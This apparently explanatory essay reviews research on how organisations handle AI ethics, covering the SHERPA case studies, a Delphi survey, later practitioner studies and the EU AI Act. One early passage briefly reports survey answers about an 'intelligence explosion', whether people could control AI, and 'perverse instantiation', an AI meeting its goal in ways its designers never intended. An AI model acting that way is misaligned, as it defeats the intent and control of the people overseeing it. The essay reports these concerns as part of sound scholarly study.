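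After moving a few answers between questions, the team analysed 42 answers to this question. Lack of transparency appeared in 19 of them, bias and lack of privacy in 17 each, and loss of human decision-making in 12. Only three mentioned jobs disappearing.

Stahl combined the results with those of the case studies in a list of 39 issues. His list includes the "awakening" of AI without giving its source, but the Delphi report shows that it came from two of the experts. One raised the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and asked how humans and machines would then live together. The other asked whether people could control AI, especially deep learning, a question that Santiago and colleagues describe as a concern about the immediate future. So only one of the two answers clearly concerned a long-term issue.

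Another answer, which the team grouped under unforeseeable impacts, used "perverse instantiation", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when an AI achieves the goal it was given in a way its designers never wanted.

These experts could name any issue, including ones an employer could do nothing about, yet hardly any of them chose a long-term one. Organisations' limited influence is therefore unlikely to fully explain why the interviewees did not raise long-term issues. The survey's limit of three answers probably also reduced mentions of them, because an expert who worried about superintelligence might have ranked it fourth. Stahl suggests that scholars may also fear seeming unserious if they discuss a staple of science fiction, though the survey's anonymity should have reduced that worry.

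In the second round, in 2020, the experts did get a prompt. They rated all 39 issues from 1 to 5 for reach (how many people an issue affects), significance (how much it affects them) and attention (how likely it is to cause public debate). About 25 people rated each issue, so small differences in the ratings mean little.

Prompting mattered for some issues. Nobody mentioned the environmental impact of AI in the first round, but once it was on the list, its average score put it in the top 18. The disappearance of jobs also reached the top 18.

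The "awakening" of AI did not benefit in the same way. Its description now covered the singularity, machine consciousness and superintelligence, and it scored 3.01, ranking 35th of 39. The experts ranked it fourth for attention but near the bottom for reach and significance, meaning they expected the public to argue about it but did not think it would affect many people or affect them much. If the SHERPA interviewers had asked about superintelligence in 2018, they might well have found a similar lack of concern, although managers and engineers could have answered differently from this panel.

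Ryan and colleagues thought trust mattered more to organisations than to academics, but the difference may come from how the researchers asked. In the survey's first round, the experts hardly mentioned trustworthiness, which seems to support Ryan and colleagues. However, the organisations had a prompt, because trust was on the interviewers' checklist, and the experts also rated "lack of trust" fairly highly when the second round listed it.

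### The long-term issues since 2021

Stahl considered the long-term issues "not particularly urgent", largely because he did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, in the coming decades. Writing in 2021, he was agnostic about whether AGI was possible, but he called progress towards it "exceedingly slow". He also observed that most policy documents ignored these issues, on the unstated assumption that they needed no policy.

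AI has since advanced much faster than he expected, and that assumption now looks risky. Faster progress leaves less time to settle the moral status of machines but doesn't make the question any easier, so the long-term issues remain long-term in the sense that Ryan and colleagues gave the term.

None of the 13 organisations was developing the most advanced general-purpose AI models, so the case studies cannot show how the companies building them viewed the long-term issues. Those companies have far more influence over these issues than a farm software supplier or a city council.

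## What did the organisations do about these problems, and what has been learned since?

Ryan and colleagues describe ethical problems and leave remedies to later work. In the companion paper, Stahl and colleagues sort the same organisations' responses into five groups: awareness and reflection, technical measures, human oversight, ethics training, and balancing competing goods. The first two groups are mostly things the organisations were doing, while the other three are mostly opinions about what someone ought to do.

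### The five groups of responses

Interviewees knew about the public debate on AI ethics and thought it relevant to their work. Some organisations consulted outside stakeholders, had ethics review boards, or followed codes of ethics and professional standards, but Stahl and colleagues do not identify which ones. Interviewees in the government and smart-city cases said they did not want personal data, and some in the smart-city and retail cases tried to collect as little as possible, which limits what can be leaked or misused.

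The organisations' most concrete measures were technical. The organisations in the employee-monitoring, agriculture and brain-research cases encrypted data. The agriculture company also hired penetration testers, outsiders who, with the owner's permission, attack a system to find its weaknesses. The telecoms company in the cybersecurity case held regular hackathons and sent its staff fake phishing emails to test them.

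The organisations in the government and smart-city cases used k-anonymity, which makes each person in a dataset indistinguishable from at least k−1 others. If k is 5, a record might give an age band and a district instead of a birth date and an address, so that at least five people share each combination of age band and district. Someone who knows a neighbour's age and district then cannot tell which of those people's records is the neighbour's. A well-known weakness of the method is that if all of those people have the same illness, the records still reveal the neighbour's illness. Interviewees in the brain-research and cybersecurity cases, who had more technical expertise, were warier of relying on technical solutions to privacy problems.

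Interviewees proposed that people should supervise AI and that organisations should have procedures for when something goes wrong. Stahl and colleagues cite the agriculture, smart-city and retail cases on this point, but leave out the clearest example, the German health insurer whose employees make the final decision on claims that software has flagged.

"Research and Practice of AI Ethics" oddly counts ethics training among the organisations' responses, although its discussion of the subject describes no training. It does make the useful observation that software designers often have to make ethical decisions, but few of them have learned ethical analysis.

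The last group covers trade-offs, such as the one between openness and commercial secrecy. In the retail case, the fear was that people who knew how an algorithm worked could game it. The supply-chain firm suggested, as a compromise, that a company keep the details private but publish its general principles and code of conduct. Stahl and colleagues conclude from the government case that public bodies need their own technical expertise if they cannot find mutually beneficial partnerships with companies.

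### A small part of the proposed measures

Stahl and colleagues' main result is that organisations were well aware of the ethical debate but used only a small part of the measures proposed in the literature. They compared the cases with measures at three levels: public policy, guidance such as standards and design methods, and corporate governance. They listed only a selection of the proposed measures, and they cite a review that had identified 106 strategies.

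Stahl and colleagues do not count how many of the listed measures the organisations used. Comparing the organisations' practice with the list is also somewhat unfair, because a company cannot pass a law or set up a regulator. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that companies do not generally work at the policy level, but they found little use of corporate governance either. Interviewees seldom mentioned risk management, data governance or corporate social responsibility.

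Some organisations may have had such arrangements without mentioning them. Stahl and colleagues suggest that interviewees may not have connected corporate governance with AI ethics, or that measures such as anonymisation were already part of a wider system of data governance. The interviews also included few questions about remedies, so the number of measures reported may understate the number in use.

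The finding about the measures' purpose is stronger. All the technical measures concerned the control and protection of data, which the GDPR regulates. The companion paper describes no test for biased results and no routine check of a system's accuracy, though many interviewees said that technical robustness was one of the main ways to keep their systems ethical and safe. No measures addressed long-term issues, which Stahl and colleagues call absent in one passage and "occasionally mentioned in passing" in another.

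Interviewees also hardly ever spoke of human rights, even when discussing privacy. The main exception is the Austrian supply-chain firm, which the companion paper describes as explicitly trying to preserve human rights. The firm needed a human rights policy to receive public funding, which suggests that human rights entered company policy when a funder required it. The firm also acknowledged that the most profitable use of AI often creates difficulties for companies in its industry.

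Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a Service*, argue that organisations made little use of the available tools partly because the tools were flawed. Some were so flexible that a company could choose whichever definition of fairness suited it, while others were too strict to allow for differences between, say, a hospital and a school. Many could detect a biased dataset but gave little help in correcting it. Developers also tended to treat the tools as a one-off test. Bleher and Braun (2023), in *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, list further explanations from the literature, including weak incentives, too many tools, and uncertainty about who should take the lead.

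### Did later studies find the same?

An early comparison comes from Spain, where researchers used 22 semi-structured interviews and two focus groups to study how companies applied ethical principles to AI. They found many practices, which they grouped under principles, privacy, explainability and fairness. Interviewees also raised accountability and governance. This is a wider range than the data protection measures in the SHERPA cases, but the Spanish researchers asked directly about practices, so they were more likely to find them. They recommended measures including rules for specific sectors and training in ethics.

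The best overview of later work is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026). It covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of AI practitioners, published from 2019 to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft makes one of the fairness toolkits that the review discusses.

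The review supports the finding about privacy. In studies published between 2019 and 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. Privacy was the main concern they raised, because of the GDPR and a similar Californian law. Four of the 161 studies surveyed practitioners on which ethical issues mattered most, and privacy came first in all four. The rest of the ranking varied, with fairness and transparency fairly high in two surveys and lower in the other two.

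In a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, which the review summarises, a representative sample of the US population gave more weight to privacy, transparency and accountability than AI practitioners did. So even if privacy is practitioners' main concern, they may care about it less than the people whose data they use.

The range of measures has changed since 2018. Deng and colleagues report that from 2023 onwards more companies had regular procedures for testing fairness, explaining models and documenting their development, and staff assigned to this work. Before 2022, many practitioners had never heard of the software toolkits for such tests. By 2025, Habiba and colleagues found that practitioners in Germany had formal requirements for explainability, which came from regulation, customers' demands, risk management and internal ethics policies.

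Adding more measures did not always improve protection. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant. In another, some tried to prevent sex discrimination by deleting the data on sex, which does not work if a model can infer a person's sex from other information. More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that practitioners lacked expertise or training, and more than 120 reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development.

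Three recent studies show different parts of the picture:

| Study | Sample and method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vaast (2025), as summarised by Deng and colleagues | The same 26 practitioners, interviewed in 2020 and again in 2023 | They saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important |
| *Implementing AI ethics in practice and the question of 'who?'* (2025) | Semi-structured interviews with managers and developers at three companies | The companies divided the work differently; the researchers propose four general ways of assigning it |
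| *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) | A survey of 15 people on the EU's AI Act, with 58 questions | Legal and liability risks were the most common worry about non-compliance |

Vaast's study is the most informative about change because the same people answered both times. However, it records how practitioners saw the shift, which may differ from what their companies did. In Vaast's study, as in others, practitioners feared that ethics work could become a box-ticking exercise.

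Stahl and colleagues left open which issues belong to organisations and which to policymakers, regulators and professional bodies. The newer three-company study addresses a similar question on a smaller scale by examining who should do the ethics work inside a company. This matters when designers without ethics training make the decisions by default.

In the 2026 survey, 12 of the 15 respondents were worried about legal and liability risks, 10 about reputation and 8 about contractual or commercial consequences. Fewer named data or privacy incidents. These answers show how a company can come to see an ethical duty mainly as a risk to itself, though privacy had not necessarily become less important to the respondents, because the question was about the consequences of breaking the law.

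All these studies rely on what people say about their own work. *We are not Future-ready* (2025), an interview study of AI developers in Europe, warns that participants may give socially desirable answers. The researchers sent the interview guide in advance so participants could prepare, which probably produced fuller answers but also gave people time to choose presentable ones. The same caution applies to the SHERPA interviewees, who said they took ethics seriously.

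Overall, the later evidence confirms that regulation strongly influences which issues companies deal with. Practitioners in several studies used the risk of breaking the law to persuade managers to pay for ethics work. In 2018 this influence favoured data protection, but companies have done more about other issues as existing and expected laws have come to cover them.

### Generative AI

None of the ten cases involved generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Deng and colleagues found that generative AI has made some old problems harder. Testers can compare how often a fraud detection system flags different groups because its answers are limited, but a chatbot can write almost anything, and practitioners struggle to define a "fair" output or work out which groups it might affect. They also worry about false statements, emotional manipulation and an inappropriate tone, and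 the older fairness toolkits offer little help with these.

Responsibility has also become harder to assign, because generative AI can involve more companies. One company may train a model, another may build a product on it, and a third may use the product. The product's maker often cannot see how the model was trained, and the model's developer may have no access to data from real users. The insurance case already had a simple version of this problem, because the data centre left it to insurers to inform the people they covered.

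There is still little evidence on how much practitioners' priorities have changed. Most of the 161 studies dealt with older, predictive systems, and Deng and colleagues doubt that all the studies' findings apply to generative AI. They call for research inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, where commercial pressure and possible harms may be greater. Their review stops in August 2025, so it does not cover how practitioners have responded to models released since.

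Regulation remained prominent in the evidence that exists. *Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability for Scalable and Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) reports interviews with people at large organisations that were adopting generative AI. One interviewee said the AI Act had made compliance much more prominent than it was with earlier technologies. Another described auditors asking for a list of every application that used generative AI or machine learning. A third did not know how compliance was ensured.

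### Which issues does the law now cover?

Ryan and colleagues proposed a further study of which ethical issues the law already regulates, and how this varies between countries. In 2018 the GDPR was the main law interviewees had in mind. The EU has since adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024 according to *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (2025). The Act bans some uses of AI and sets stricter requirements for uses it classes as high-risk. These requirements cover the quality of training data, accuracy, cybersecurity, record-keeping and human oversight, so they address several of the cases' problems with reliability, bias and responsibility. The high-risk list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers, and AI that assesses risk or sets prices in health insurance. The insurance entry does not mention checking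 claims for fraud, as the German insurer's software did. The list also omits software that advises farmers. A separate rule may also affect operators such as Helsinki. It requires that people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious.

The bans have applied since February 2025, and the rules for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the chatbot rule and most of the high-risk requirements were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as employment and insurance. Readers therefore cannot tell from the 2024 text alone which of these requirements bind a company in December 2026. The Act largely leaves out several issues from the cases, including job losses, farmers' weak bargaining position and conflicts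 between public and commercial aims. Privacy and consent are still mainly matters for the GDPR.

A legal duty may still change little in practice. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and fills in documents without changing its decisions. They recommend that regulators ask companies to justify trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. They also observe that companies often hire staff and write policies before a law takes effect.

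Ryan and colleagues' paper seems to have prompted little detailed published criticism. Bleher and Braun's article on the gap between theory and practice, published in the same journal two years later, does not cite it.
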